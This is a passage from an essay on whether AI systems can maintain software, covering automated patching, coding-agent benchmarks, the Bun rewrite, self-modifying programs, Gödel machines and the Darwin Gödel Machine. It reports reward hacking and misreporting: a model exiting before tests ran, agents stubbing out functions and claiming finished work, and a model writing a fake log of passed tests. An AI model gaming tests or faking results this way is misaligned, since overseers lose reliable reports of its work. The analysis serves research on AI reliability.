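Language models have since replaced random changes as the usual source of automated patches. They can read the code, its comments and a description of the fault, so they are unlikely to start by deleting the password check. But a model trained to pass tests can find new ways to pass them without doing the task. OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model in training had learned to make programs exit before all the tests had run, which the grading system counted as success. Hidden tests reduce this problem because a model can't write code to fit tests it hasn't seen, but a hidden test detects a wrong patch only if the test's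 author anticipated a situation in which the patch fails. The failure that Qi and colleagues described has become less crude, and probably much less common, but tests alone still can't rule it out.

### Can language models correct their own answers?

A language model can review an answer without tests by rereading it. If this worked well, the model would contain its own standard of correctness, and a program made of such models could correct itself on tasks that nobody has written a specification for.

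Early results were discouraging. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked language models to review their answers to reasoning problems without telling them whether the answers were right, and accuracy generally fell. Some earlier studies that reported successful self-correction had given the models outside help by using the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising.

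A model that reviews its own answers can make them worse overall even if it corrects many mistakes. Suppose it answers 80 percent of questions correctly, then corrects 30 percent of its wrong answers on review but spoils 10 percent of its right ones. It gains 6 points and loses 8, so its accuracy falls to 78 percent. If later reviews correct and spoil answers at the same rates, accuracy approaches 75 percent, the level at which gains and losses are equal. A model that started at 60 percent would improve towards the same level.

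Better models therefore need more careful reviews. A model that is right 95 percent of the time gives 19 right answers for every wrong one. If a review corrects 30 percent of the wrong answers, it has to spoil fewer than 1.6 percent of the right ones to raise accuracy. Repairing a stable program poses a similar problem, because most of the code already works and a careless repair can break it.

Some of the early weakness arose because models didn't look for mistakes. Ken Tsui found in 2025 that many models would correct a mistake in a user's message but not the same mistake in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of this difference. So the models could often recognise the error but didn't start checking unless something prompted them.

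Training can teach a model to check its own work without being prompted. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its R1 model had learned to re-examine and revise its reasoning when training rewarded it for correct final answers. Companies now train many models this way, and these models can correct some of their own mistakes before answering, with no outside feedback at the time. So the negative results of 2023 are no longer a good description of language models in general.

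R1's training relied heavily on mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with tests. Millions of its attempts could therefore be marked automatically, and the model learned habits of checking that tended to produce answers that passed. The same habits are harder to train for questions that can't be marked this way, such as whether a redesign will make a program easier to maintain in ten years. A model may carry over good habits from mathematics to these questions, but its developers have fewer ways to find out whether it has.

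Feedback from a tool changes the expected accuracy because the model no longer has to work out by itself which answers to revise. Suppose the model that is right 80 percent of the time has a reliable test that rejects every wrong answer and accepts every right one. The model then leaves its right answers alone. If it still corrects 30 percent of the wrong ones in each round, accuracy rises to 86 percent after one round and 90 percent after two. After ten rounds it is above 99 percent, provided that each new attempt has the same chance of success. In practice the remaining problems are usually harder, so accuracy rises more slowly.

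Formal proofs come close to this ideal because the proof checker rejects every invalid step. This helps explain why AI systems improved so quickly on the Verina tasks. Ordinary tests give weaker feedback because they also accept some wrong answers. A model that keeps trying until it passes a weak test may end up with the kind of patch GenProg produced.

A second language model can also act as the reviewer. It probably helps most if its training differed from the first model's, because models with similar training are likely to make the same mistakes, much as the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. Even then, agreement between two models is weaker evidence than a test that runs the program.

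The Boeing 787's generator fault shows how an outside test can complement a model's judgement. Ordinary tests that ran for a few hours would have passed, because the counter in the generator's control unit took 248 days to overflow. A model reading the code could conclude that the counter was too small. The model might be wrong, since another part of the program could reset the counter in time. A test could check this by setting the counter just below its limit, running the unit for a minute and observing whether it went into failsafe mode.

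## Whether AI systems can take over maintenance

The maintenance argument infers that software needs people because it needs maintenance. That inference was safe while only people could find and repair faults in a large program they hadn't written. AI systems now do some of this work on real software, so researchers can check how much of it still needs a person.

### A contest in finding and patching faults

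DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge for systems that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 70 vulnerabilities in 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the competing systems together found 54 of the vulnerabilities (77 percent) and patched 43 (61 percent).

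DARPA's announcement of the results gave higher figures of 86 percent found and 68 percent patched. These match 54 and 43 of the 63 challenges in the final, a total given in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. By either set of figures, the systems did much better than in the semifinal a year earlier, when they found 37 percent and patched 25 percent.

The systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied patches for 11 of them, all in Java programs. The systems patched none of the six real vulnerabilities in C programs.

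DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task, but a task could be as small as showing that a vulnerability exists, and several teams could succeed at the same task. Together, the teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models and patched 54 different vulnerabilities, planted and real, which comes to about $6,600 per vulnerability. An owner running only one system would presumably pay much less.

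The AI systems took 45 minutes on average to produce a patch. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* compares this with 491 days in healthcare and 60 to 90 days in other sectors. The comparison overstates the AI systems' advantage, because an organisation's delay usually includes testing and installing a patch as well as writing it. A hospital that can't switch off a machine for an update will still have to wait, even if the patch is ready.

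A contest patch can also satisfy the organisers' checks and still be wrong, as many of GenProg's patches were. Work on real software is a better test. DARPA afterwards offered the finalists $1.4 million to use their systems on important open-source programs and work with the maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities by the time this work ended in March 2026.

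### The Firefox searches

Firefox's developers had been finding and fixing vulnerabilities for more than 20 years when they began using AI to search the code. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) quotes their account of two searches. The first, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. The second, with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, found 271 vulnerabilities, which the developers fixed in Firefox 150.

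Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 180 of the 271 vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos found as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low, according to PPC Land. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* suggested that many were minor, because the official list of repairs credited only three entries to Claude, but Mozilla combines faults that it finds internally into a few large entries. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found all of them, but some had been in the code for up to 20 years, according to The Decoder, and no human researcher had reported them.

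Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that a few months earlier, maintainers of open-source projects had mostly known AI-generated bug reports as "unwanted slop". Anyone can easily produce a plausible false report, but a maintainer has to take time to work out that it is false. The models have since improved, and Mozilla has built a system that lets the AI write and run a test for each suspected fault. Maintainers don't have to read a report if its test doesn't reproduce the problem.

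The searches did not immediately reduce the work for people. Mozilla said its team had been "working around the clock" since February. It resolved 423 security faults in April 2026, compared with the previous monthly record of 76, set in March. As with the Linux kernel, finding faults faster leaves maintainers with a backlog unless they also repair them faster.

### Do such searches run out of faults?

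The first search of Firefox did not find all the faults, since the second found 12 times as many. It may have found most of those that Opus 4.6 could find. One model can repeatedly miss a fault that a better one finds easily, so a search that stops producing results shows only that the model used has found all it can.

Researchers could estimate how many faults remain by running two separate searches on the same version of a program and comparing the lists. Suppose one search finds 200 faults and the other finds 100, including 50 that are on the first list. The first search caught half of the faults the second one found, so it probably caught about half of all the faults, which puts the total around 400. If only five faults were on both lists, the estimate would be 4,000. Either figure is likely to be too low, because some faults are easier to find and both searches will tend to find those.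 The Firefox results don't allow this calculation, because the developers repaired the faults the first model found before they released the second model's results.

The number of repairs over time also helps show whether the stock of faults is shrinking. In the repair arithmetic, if maintainers suddenly find faults five times as fast, monthly repairs jump to five times the usual number, then fall back to the old level as the stock shrinks to a fifth of its former size. A spike like the one in April could reflect a large one-off reduction in the stock, but a bottomless stock would also produce a sharp rise at first. If repairs later decline while the same models keep searching just as hard, the stock is shrinking.

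Mozilla also plans to have the AI check every new change to the code. This may matter more in the long run than searching the old code, since it would catch some new faults before they add to the existing ones.

### Changing the same program again and again

Fixing a fault usually takes a small change to a program somebody else designed. Long-term upkeep also includes adding features and adapting the program to new environments, often while building on one's own earlier work. Several benchmarks from 2026 test such upkeep by having AI agents (language models that can edit files and use other tools) change the same program repeatedly.

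| Benchmark | What the agents do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-CI | Bring existing Python programs up to a later version, in up to 20 rounds | Two of 20 models broke nothing in more than half of the tasks |
| SlopCodeBench | Build small programs and extend them three to eight times in all | The best model passed every test at 14.8% of the stages |
| Multi-step SWE | Carry large programs through 5 to 15 major changes | The best model completed 18.5% of its attempts |

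#### Breaking what used to work

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks from the histories of 68 real programs. Each task has a starting version and a target version, which are 233 days apart on average. In each round, one agent studied the failing tests and wrote up to five requirements, and a second agent changed the code to meet them.

Most models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models did so in more than half, and each company's newer models did better than its older ones. These results probably understate how well agents do in normal use, because the rules barred the agents from running the tests themselves, a restriction that would make a human programmer break things more often too.

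Regressions became more common as the rounds went on for 12 of the 20 models, which is close to what chance would produce. All 20 models wrote code that scored worse than human code on a measure of maintainability, even though most followed the usual layout and naming rules more closely than people did.

#### Complexity that builds up

Agents in SWE-CI inherit a human design, but in *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) they start from nothing and then have to extend their own code. In one task, they first write a program that searches Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then more complicated kinds of search, and finally three more languages. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into the whole program has to undo them later, much as the telephone switch's programmers had to undo the assumption that phones stay in one place.

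Orlanski and colleagues measured *erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It rose in 77 percent of the agents' runs. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding cases to the program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240. Among 473 human-written programs, erosion rose in 53 percent, and its average level was half that of the agents' code.

This comparison is inexact. The agents' programs were new and gained a whole feature at each stage, while many of the human-written ones were mature. A young program that is growing quickly often becomes more complex whoever writes it. The researchers also sampled at most 30 changes from each program's history.

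The agents also did worse in later stages. Programs passed the tests of their main new features in 64.6 percent of stages at the start but 35.5 percent at the end, and the average cost of a stage more than doubled. Some of this may be because the later features were harder.

Instructions that listed bad habits to avoid made the first version of the program simpler, but in most cases complexity still grew from there. The programs also passed slightly fewer tests. One model, GPT-5.4, produced code that improved from start to finish under these instructions, so decline is not inevitable even for the models in this test. None of the agents had a separate task of simplifying the code, which Lehman said is necessary to keep a program's complexity from growing.

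#### Larger programs and newer models

The strongest models available in the autumn of 2026 still had trouble. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine of them on 69 tasks, such as writing an interpreter for version 5.1 of the Lua programming language and then updating it release by release to version 5.5. Each step had a time limit of two to four hours. An attempt succeeded only if the agent passed every step.

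Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8 percent of its steps and completing the task in 18.5 percent of its attempts. If the passed steps had been spread evenly across tasks, it would have completed only about 1 percent of eight-step tasks, so its successes must have been concentrated in certain tasks. On 38 of the 69 tasks, no model succeeded in four attempts.

Across all the models, the share of attempts with no failures fell from 34.9 percent in the first fifth of a task to 9.0 percent in the last. That share can only fall as a task goes on, so the pass rate for individual steps is more informative. It dropped from 40.7 to 27.8 percent. Steps passed 70.2 percent of the time after a success and 14.1 percent of the time after a failure.

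Bad early work may have made the later steps harder. But an agent that fails one step of a difficult task would probably fail the next one anyway, and because most of the checks also retested earlier features, one unrepaired fault could make an agent fail several steps. Zeng and colleagues plan to separate these causes by giving agents a correct version of the program at the start of each step. They cite *SWE-Milestone* (2026), among other benchmarks, for this kind of comparison. Orlanski and colleagues report that pass rates on that benchmark fell from 80 to 38 percent when agents built on their own code, which suggests that accumulated mistakes account for much of the decline.

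Agents rarely failed for lack of time. In 52 percent of the failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no shortcomings, often with more than an hour left. Many agents had tested their code only against their own understanding of the instructions. One agent reversed the order of two items in an email command to match a test it had written, even though this contradicted the official standard in its folder. Successful attempts at the same steps more often used an independent check, such as an official test suite or a comparison with the original program.

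### Moving Bun to another language

The rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, shows what AI agents can do when an independent check covers almost everything. Bun has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how agents translated the program's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun, employs Sumner and makes the model he used, so most of the figures come from people with an interest in the result.

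Bun had recurring memory errors. Its programmers had to specify each point where the program should release memory, and they sometimes forgot or released the same memory twice. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the remaining mistakes, so switching to Rust was likely to reduce the number of new faults.

Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Such estimates are often too low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years, because developers keep adding features to the old program that the new one also needs.

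The work went roughly like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions down as a guide for the other agents.
2. Agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, then tried the method on three files.
3. Up to 64 agents at a time translated all 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the new code, two others looked for mistakes in it, and another made the corrections.
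4. Agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then through the failing tests, until every test passed on Linux, macOS and Windows.

This would have cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges its customers. Sumner monitored the work and stepped in when it went wrong. Early on, agents working in the same folder kept undoing each other's changes. Later, when told to make the code compile, they put empty placeholders in place of functions that did not compile. In both cases he had Claude change the instructions, then let the agents continue. A person noticed these problems in this project, though another AI system might have noticed them.

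Bun's test suite made the project feasible. It makes more than a million checks, and because it is written in TypeScript, it worked on the Rust version without changes. SlopCodeBench's agents had no access to the tests and had to work out from a description what a program should do. Bun's agents could run the tests to find out, and they also had the old program to copy, so they did not have to decide how Bun should behave or how to organise most of its code.

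#### How the new version has fared

By July 2026 the team knew of 19 regressions from the rewrite and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Rust leaves a certain kind of check out of the finished program, and one of these checks contained a necessary step, which was silently lost with it. The rewrite also fixed 128 faults in the old version. If the whole rewrite counts as one large repair, it introduced about 0.15 known faults for each one it removed, which is at the low end of the human rates for operating systems. The true figure is higher if some regressions have gone unnoticed.

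Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used programming tool, has run on the new version since June. Sumner wrote that "barely anyone noticed". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked inside his copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust files, which confirms at least that Anthropic had put the new version into use. Prisma, a company that runs other people's programs on Bun, had struggled with memory leaks and connections that failed to recover after a pause. It reported that the Rust version handled the same situations perfectly.

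The first stable release, *Bun 1.4* (2026), followed in August, and its developers say it fixes more than 2,900 issues. That count covers everything since version 1.3.0, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the rewrite. In the changelog *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs*, kt3k (2026) lists 36 security problems that the developers patched in the week they adopted the new code, but doesn't say whether the rewrite caused them.

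A few months of use is too short to show whether the new code will be easy to maintain. The agents translated the old program file by file and kept its structure, so any rigidity in its design probably remains. About 4 percent of the code is in sections where Rust's automatic memory checks don't fully apply, though Sumner expects this share to fall.

Still, the choice of language had seemed almost impossible to change, and it changed in less than two weeks. Willison quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who said that programming languages "used to be LOCK IN, and they're increasingly not so". If AI can undo the lock-in Lanier complained of this easily wherever good tests exist, rigidity is a weaker reason to expect old software to fail, although a great deal of old software lacks such tests.

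People still help maintain Bun. Automatic tests feed unusual input to its parsers day and night, and when one fails, Claude reproduces the fault and writes a repair. This is close to a self-correcting system for one class of faults, except that a person reviews each repair before it goes into the code. The tests had run 100 billion times by July and led to only about 15 repairs, so reviewing them can't have taken much time.

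### Diagnosing failures in running systems

When DynamoDB went down, the AWS engineers had no test for checking whether an answer was right, and they had to work out what was happening while customers waited. OpenRCA (2025), an early benchmark for AI on similar work, used records of 335 failures in three business systems to test whether models could identify when each failure began, which component caused it and why. The best model answered about 11 percent correctly. The models tested are now around two years old, so this result is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

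OpenRCA also supplied recorded data, so a model could not run an experiment, such as the second reset that Oxide's engineers tried on their network card. An agent that controls a live system can experiment, but its mistakes affect real users.

Some failures in Multi-step SWE are relevant to Cantrill's claim that engineers contribute curiosity and rigour as well as intelligence. One agent saw that a program returned an invalid number where the documentation required zero, but accepted the result because the previous release had done the same. It stopped with more than three hours left. Another agent's own checking tool flagged 11 parts of the code, and the agent judged them acceptable. A good engineer would have investigated the invalid number and the flagged code.

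But other agents did look further. On a task about encrypted connections, Claude Opus 5.5 found an official testing tool among the packages on its machine, built it and repaired the faults it exposed. In another task, an agent upgraded a component, compared the program with the original, noticed that its behaviour had changed, and put the old component back. So at least some current systems can behave as Cantrill described, though not reliably.

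### AI-written code at work

Evidence from ordinary software projects is harder to interpret because it is often unclear whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Orlanski and colleagues compared 321 of their human-run projects before and after January 2024, when AI assistance was becoming common. In 59 percent of them, complexity was more concentrated afterwards. The typical increase was about half of what an agent working alone added in a single stage. Mature projects tend to become somewhat more complex anyway, so AI may have contributed little to the increase. The comparison does suggest that projects where people still review the code have not declined the way the agents' programs did.

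AI companies have published more dramatic figures about themselves. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026. This measures who wrote the code, but people may still have decided what it should do and reviewed it. In September the company said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading.

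OpenAI's figures are more informative about how often people have to help. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully still needed human intervention, Help Net Security reported in September 2026. This figure is also self-reported, and it leaves out the tasks that failed. Still, the agents finished a substantial share of their successful tasks without any help.

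That is already a large saving for a company, because its engineers can spend their time on the tasks where the agents get stuck. A system without human maintainers would have nobody to take over those tasks. It could leave many of them undone for years, but it would need another way to handle any that stopped it from running.

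## Faults carried through self-modification

A bad repair to Linux doesn't impair the programmer's own abilities, so somebody can correct the mistake later. But a program that changes its own code, weights or design (*self-modification*) can damage the parts it uses to find and repair faults. If it keeps rewriting itself, it might therefore make one bad change and never recover.

The argument about self-modification concerns serious faults, meaning those that leave the program unable to repair itself. Most faults are not serious in this sense. While the parts that make repairs still work, ordinary faults appear and get fixed, as they do in Linux or Firefox, and their number can level off or fall.

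### How the risk compounds

If each change independently leaves a serious fault with probability q, the chance that n changes leave none is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.001 and 1,000 changes, this is 37 percent. If the program tests every change and reverses 99 percent of the serious faults, q falls to 0.00001 and the chance rises to 99 percent.

But even with those tests, a constant risk per change brings the chance back down to 37 percent after 100,000 changes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies the risks of advanced AI, makes a similar point about people in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). People who never aged would still not live for a million years unless they cut their yearly risk of a fatal accident almost to zero, which would rule out even crossing the street.

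But the risk may fall from one change to the next. The table shows the chance that every change so far has gone well, for two constant risks and two falling ones.

| Risk at each change | 100 changes | 1,000 changes | 10,000 changes | 100,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% | Practically zero |
| 0.00001 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001/k for change number k | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
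| 0.001/k² for change number k | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

If the kth change carries a risk of 0.001/k², the risks add up to no more than about 0.0016, however many changes there are. The chance that at least one change goes wrong can't exceed that sum, so the program has a better than 99.8 percent chance of never leaving itself with a serious fault. The chance of lasting success is above zero whenever the risks have a finite sum and no single change is certain to fail. If the sum is more than 1, the risks after some point add up to less than 1, and the same reasoning applies from there.

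If the kth change has a 0.001/k risk of causing failure, the sum of the risks grows without limit, so the program will fail eventually. But its chance of surviving stays above 50 percent for more than 10³⁰⁰ changes. In practice, how quickly the risk falls matters more than whether the sum is finite.

A program could lower the risk by testing later changes more. Suppose each test misses one serious fault in ten, independently of the other tests. Six tests then reduce the risk from the thousandth change by a factor of a million, or 1,000², and twelve tests reduce the risk from the millionth by a factor of a trillion, or 1,000,000². So the program needs only two more tests per change each time the number of changes grows tenfold. This calculation assumes the tests are independent, an assumption that failed for Knight and Leveson's student programs. If every test misses the same kind of fault,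 more tests can't reduce the risk from that kind.

### When the checker is at fault

The calculation also assumes that the checker keeps working. If the checker is part of the program, a change can break it, and every later version then inherits a checker that lets faults through.

If one change in 10,000 disables the checker unnoticed, the program that catches 99 percent of its serious faults still has about a 96 percent chance of getting through 1,000 changes, down from 99 percent. Over 10,000 changes, the chance drops from 90 to 37 percent, because the checker has probably failed by then, leaving later changes unchecked.

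The damage could also be gradual. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) compares it to mutations in living things. Faults that don't affect performance are hard to detect, so they could build up over many versions until together they make the program malfunction or misjudge its successors. Many of the long-lived faults in the Linux kernel did little visible harm for years, which makes this buildup plausible.

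The comparison with mutations gives less reason for pessimism than it suggests at first, because living things have copied themselves imperfectly for billions of years, and natural selection removes many of the harmful mutations. But selection works on populations, which can survive the loss of some members, while a program that overwrites its only copy can't restore an earlier version.

As a precaution, a program could keep old versions and, before replacing its checker, run the new one on thousands of deliberately broken programs that the old one had caught. This test would expose a checker that had stopped working, but not one that had inherited the old checker's weaknesses.

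### Yudkowsky's argument from chip design

Yudkowsky asked what would happen if an AI made a mistake while modifying itself, and answered with an example from chip design. Engineers can't patch a chip with 155 million transistors after making it, so they prove beforehand that the design is right. A person chooses the intermediate steps, a theorem prover generates the detailed proof, and a simple verifier checks it.

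He wrote that a machine-checked proof of ten billion steps is just as reliable as one of ten steps. People would miss errors in a proof that long, and the theorem provers of the time had too many possibilities to search without human guidance. An AI might be able to both invent large designs and verify every step. It could then "remain knowably stable in its goals" through many changes.

Proof would help because the risk would no longer start afresh with each change. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that something in the trusted base is wrong. If nothing is, no change can introduce a fault that the proofs rule out, so the chance of success is at least 99 percent after 1,000 changes and also after a million. (A computer might make a random error while checking a very long proof, but checking it again on another machine makes this risk tiny.)

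Yudkowsky offered this only as a possibility. He was answering people who said no self-modifying AI could keep the goals its designers gave it, and a single workable design would refute them. Part of his suggestion has since come true, as AI systems now find many proofs without a person choosing the steps. But nobody can yet state exactly what it means for an AI to keep its goals, so the specification is still the hard part.

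### Yampolskiy's obstacles

Yampolskiy collected reasons to doubt that software can keep improving itself. He noted that a proof applies only to the code it was written for, so the program would need a new proof after every change. But he suspected that slightly modified code would be easier to prove than completely new code. Experience with seL4 partly supports his suspicion, although some modest changes needed a lot of new proof work.

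Several of his other obstacles also bear on maintenance:

- Few changes are improvements in every respect. A new version might be better at chess but worse at poker, and the program has to decide whether that counts as progress.
- Nothing in the program judges changes to its top-level parts, because those parts judge everything else.
- The program may be too complex to understand itself, as a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works. It could even lose this ability as it grows.
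- A complete simulation of itself would fill all its memory and leave no room to record the result.
- If making a change tomorrow is as good as making it today, the program may put the change off forever. This is the *procrastination paradox*.

Most of these obstacles are harder for a program that is trying to become more intelligent than for one that only has to keep working. To judge a repair, a program can test whether the new version does the old job without the fault, which doesn't require weighing skill at chess against skill at poker. It can run the new version on a spare machine instead of simulating it. It doesn't have to understand all its code at once, just as Linux contributors maintain the kernel though none of them knows all of it. An unrepaired fault usually does some harm, which is a reason not to delay the repair. The second obstacle remains, because a program that changes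 its own checker still has to judge the result somehow.

Yampolskiy also gives a short proof that no program can deliberately improve itself. Suppose a program can't solve a problem, but can solve it after rewriting itself. The rewriting was then part of its method, he argues, so it could solve the problem from the start, which is a contradiction. The proof depends on counting anything a program could do after rewriting itself as something it can already do. Self-improvement is impossible under that definition, but a program that has to rewrite itself before it can repair a fault still ends up repairing it.

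He mentions another limit that would help a self-maintaining program. A program that optimises other programs for speed can also optimise itself. It might gain 20 percent the first time, 3 percent the second, and soon nothing. Once it has nothing left to gain, it has less reason to risk rewriting itself.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already designed a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. He named it the *Gödel machine* after the logician Kurt Gödel. According to the abstract of *Gödel Machines*, the program may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs.

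According to Schmidhuber's *2006* (2007), the machine's original software includes:

- axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself and whatever is known about the environment;
- a formal goal, such as the highest expected total of future rewards;
- a proof searcher, which works through pairs of a proof and a program until it finds a proof that using that program to rewrite the machine will serve the goal better.

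An ordinary problem solver handles the machine's tasks while the search continues. When the searcher succeeds, the machine carries out the rewrite.

The proof must show that adopting the rewrite is better than continuing to search for others. Suppose a rewrite would make the machine 5 percent faster but remove the proof searcher, which might soon have found a way to double the machine's speed. The machine can't adopt this rewrite unless it proves that the immediate gain outweighs the loss of further search. Schmidhuber's *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) concludes that each rewrite is therefore globally optimal, so the machine can't get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

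This would deal with the compounding argument, since no rewrite could make the machine worse by its own standard. But the axioms are part of the trusted base, and if they describe the hardware wrongly, a correct proof can still lead to a bad change. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly objects that proofs about the environment depend on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than ordinary statistical estimates.

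The search is also impractically slow. If each step of a proof has ten options, there are 10⁵⁰ candidate proofs of 50 steps. Many useful changes may also have no proof. For example, whether a tool for running tests helps an AI programmer depends on how the underlying language model responds to it, which nobody can work out from axioms. A Gödel machine might therefore never harm itself, but also rarely change. It would then age as Parnas described, by failing to keep up with its users' needs.

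### The Löbian obstacle

Logic sets a further limit on programs that rely on proof. Imagine a program that acts only when it has proved, in some logical system T, that the action is safe. It wants to replace itself with a faster version that follows the same rule and also uses T. This looks harmless, but the program runs into a problem when it tries to prove that the replacement is safe:

1. The old version knows that the new one will take an action only after proving in T that the action is safe.
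2. The old version can't check those proofs now, because the new version hasn't found them yet. It needs a general guarantee that whenever T proves an action safe, the action really is safe.
3. The old version has to prove this guarantee in T, because it also accepts only proofs in T.
4. Löb's theorem, which dates from 1955, states that if T proves "if T proves X, then X is true", then T proves X.
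5. So T can guarantee its own verdict on an action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. A guarantee that covered every statement would let T prove every statement, including false ones.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that, by Löb's theorem, a proof system can't prove that its own proof of a statement would be correct unless it can already prove the statement. Researchers call this the *Löbian obstacle* when it applies to AI systems that build or become their own successors.

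Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's 1931 result that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves X, then X is true". If we add to T the assumption that X is false, the enlarged system can prove that T doesn't prove X. This is equivalent to proving that the enlarged system is consistent, because T proves X exactly when assuming that X is false leads to a contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. Assuming that X is false thus leads to a contradiction, so T proves X.

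The old version can still check any proof that it has in front of it. It just can't approve all future proofs in advance.

#### Partial solutions

A program can get around the obstacle by making each version weaker than the last. A program that uses the formal system T plus the assumption that T's proofs are right can approve a successor that uses T alone, but that successor can approve only an even weaker one. A program that starts with 1,000 such assumptions, each stating that the proofs of the system below it are right, runs out of them after 1,000 rewrites.

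*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports two constructions, each of which produces an endless sequence of agents. Every agent in the sequence can justify activating the next, and none falls below a level of deductive power set at the start.

The same work also suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying program, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. A small, fixed proof checker could approve every action, while the program freely rewrote the parts that search for proofs. The checker would verify each proof before the program acted on it, so nobody would need to trust proofs in advance. This is probably the most practical answer, and it resembles Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for controlling AI. But the program can't improve its checker or repair a fault in it.

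Other researchers have changed the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and proposes two that don't. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers programs that estimate how likely a statement is by weighing arguments for and against it. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to such programs, though it is still unclear how they would work in detail.

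The obstacle supports the maintenance argument less than it first appears to. It limits what a program can prove about its successors, but it doesn't make them less reliable. Human maintainers have no advantage here, because they can't prove that their own reasoning is sound either. They rely on experience and tests, which a program can also use.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with testing. Their system starts with a single AI agent that writes code. The agent consists of a language model and a Python program that gives the model instructions and tools. The agent can rewrite the program but not the model.

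The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring so far.
2. The parent analyses records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten tasks, to confirm that it can still edit code. If it can, it may go on to more tasks, up to 200 for the best agents.
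5. The system adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise it discards it.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. The first agent had solved 20 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Among other changes, the agents had learned to replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best.

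These gains carried over to a different set of tests and a newer language model. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, which was not part of that run. With the newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19 percent for the original agent using the same model.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the system without an archive, so that each agent modified the latest working version. It did worse because one bad change made later improvements harder. This is the compounding problem on a small scale, and keeping old versions largely solved it. Suppose half of all changes destroyed an agent's ability to edit code. A single line of 80 changes with no way back would survive about once in 10²⁴ attempts, but with an archive the destructive changes would only waste half the effort. The archive also let the system recover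 from milder setbacks, since two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents.

#### Gaming the measure

An archive doesn't help if a bad version scores well on the tests. Sakana AI, which developed the system with the University of British Columbia, describes two such cases in *The Darwin Gödel Machine*.

In one case, the language model was supposed to run tests on its code but instead wrote a fake log showing that the tests had passed. The log became part of the text the model was working from, so the model later treated its changes as tested. One such log in the paper lists six successful tests that supposedly took 0.001 seconds in total.

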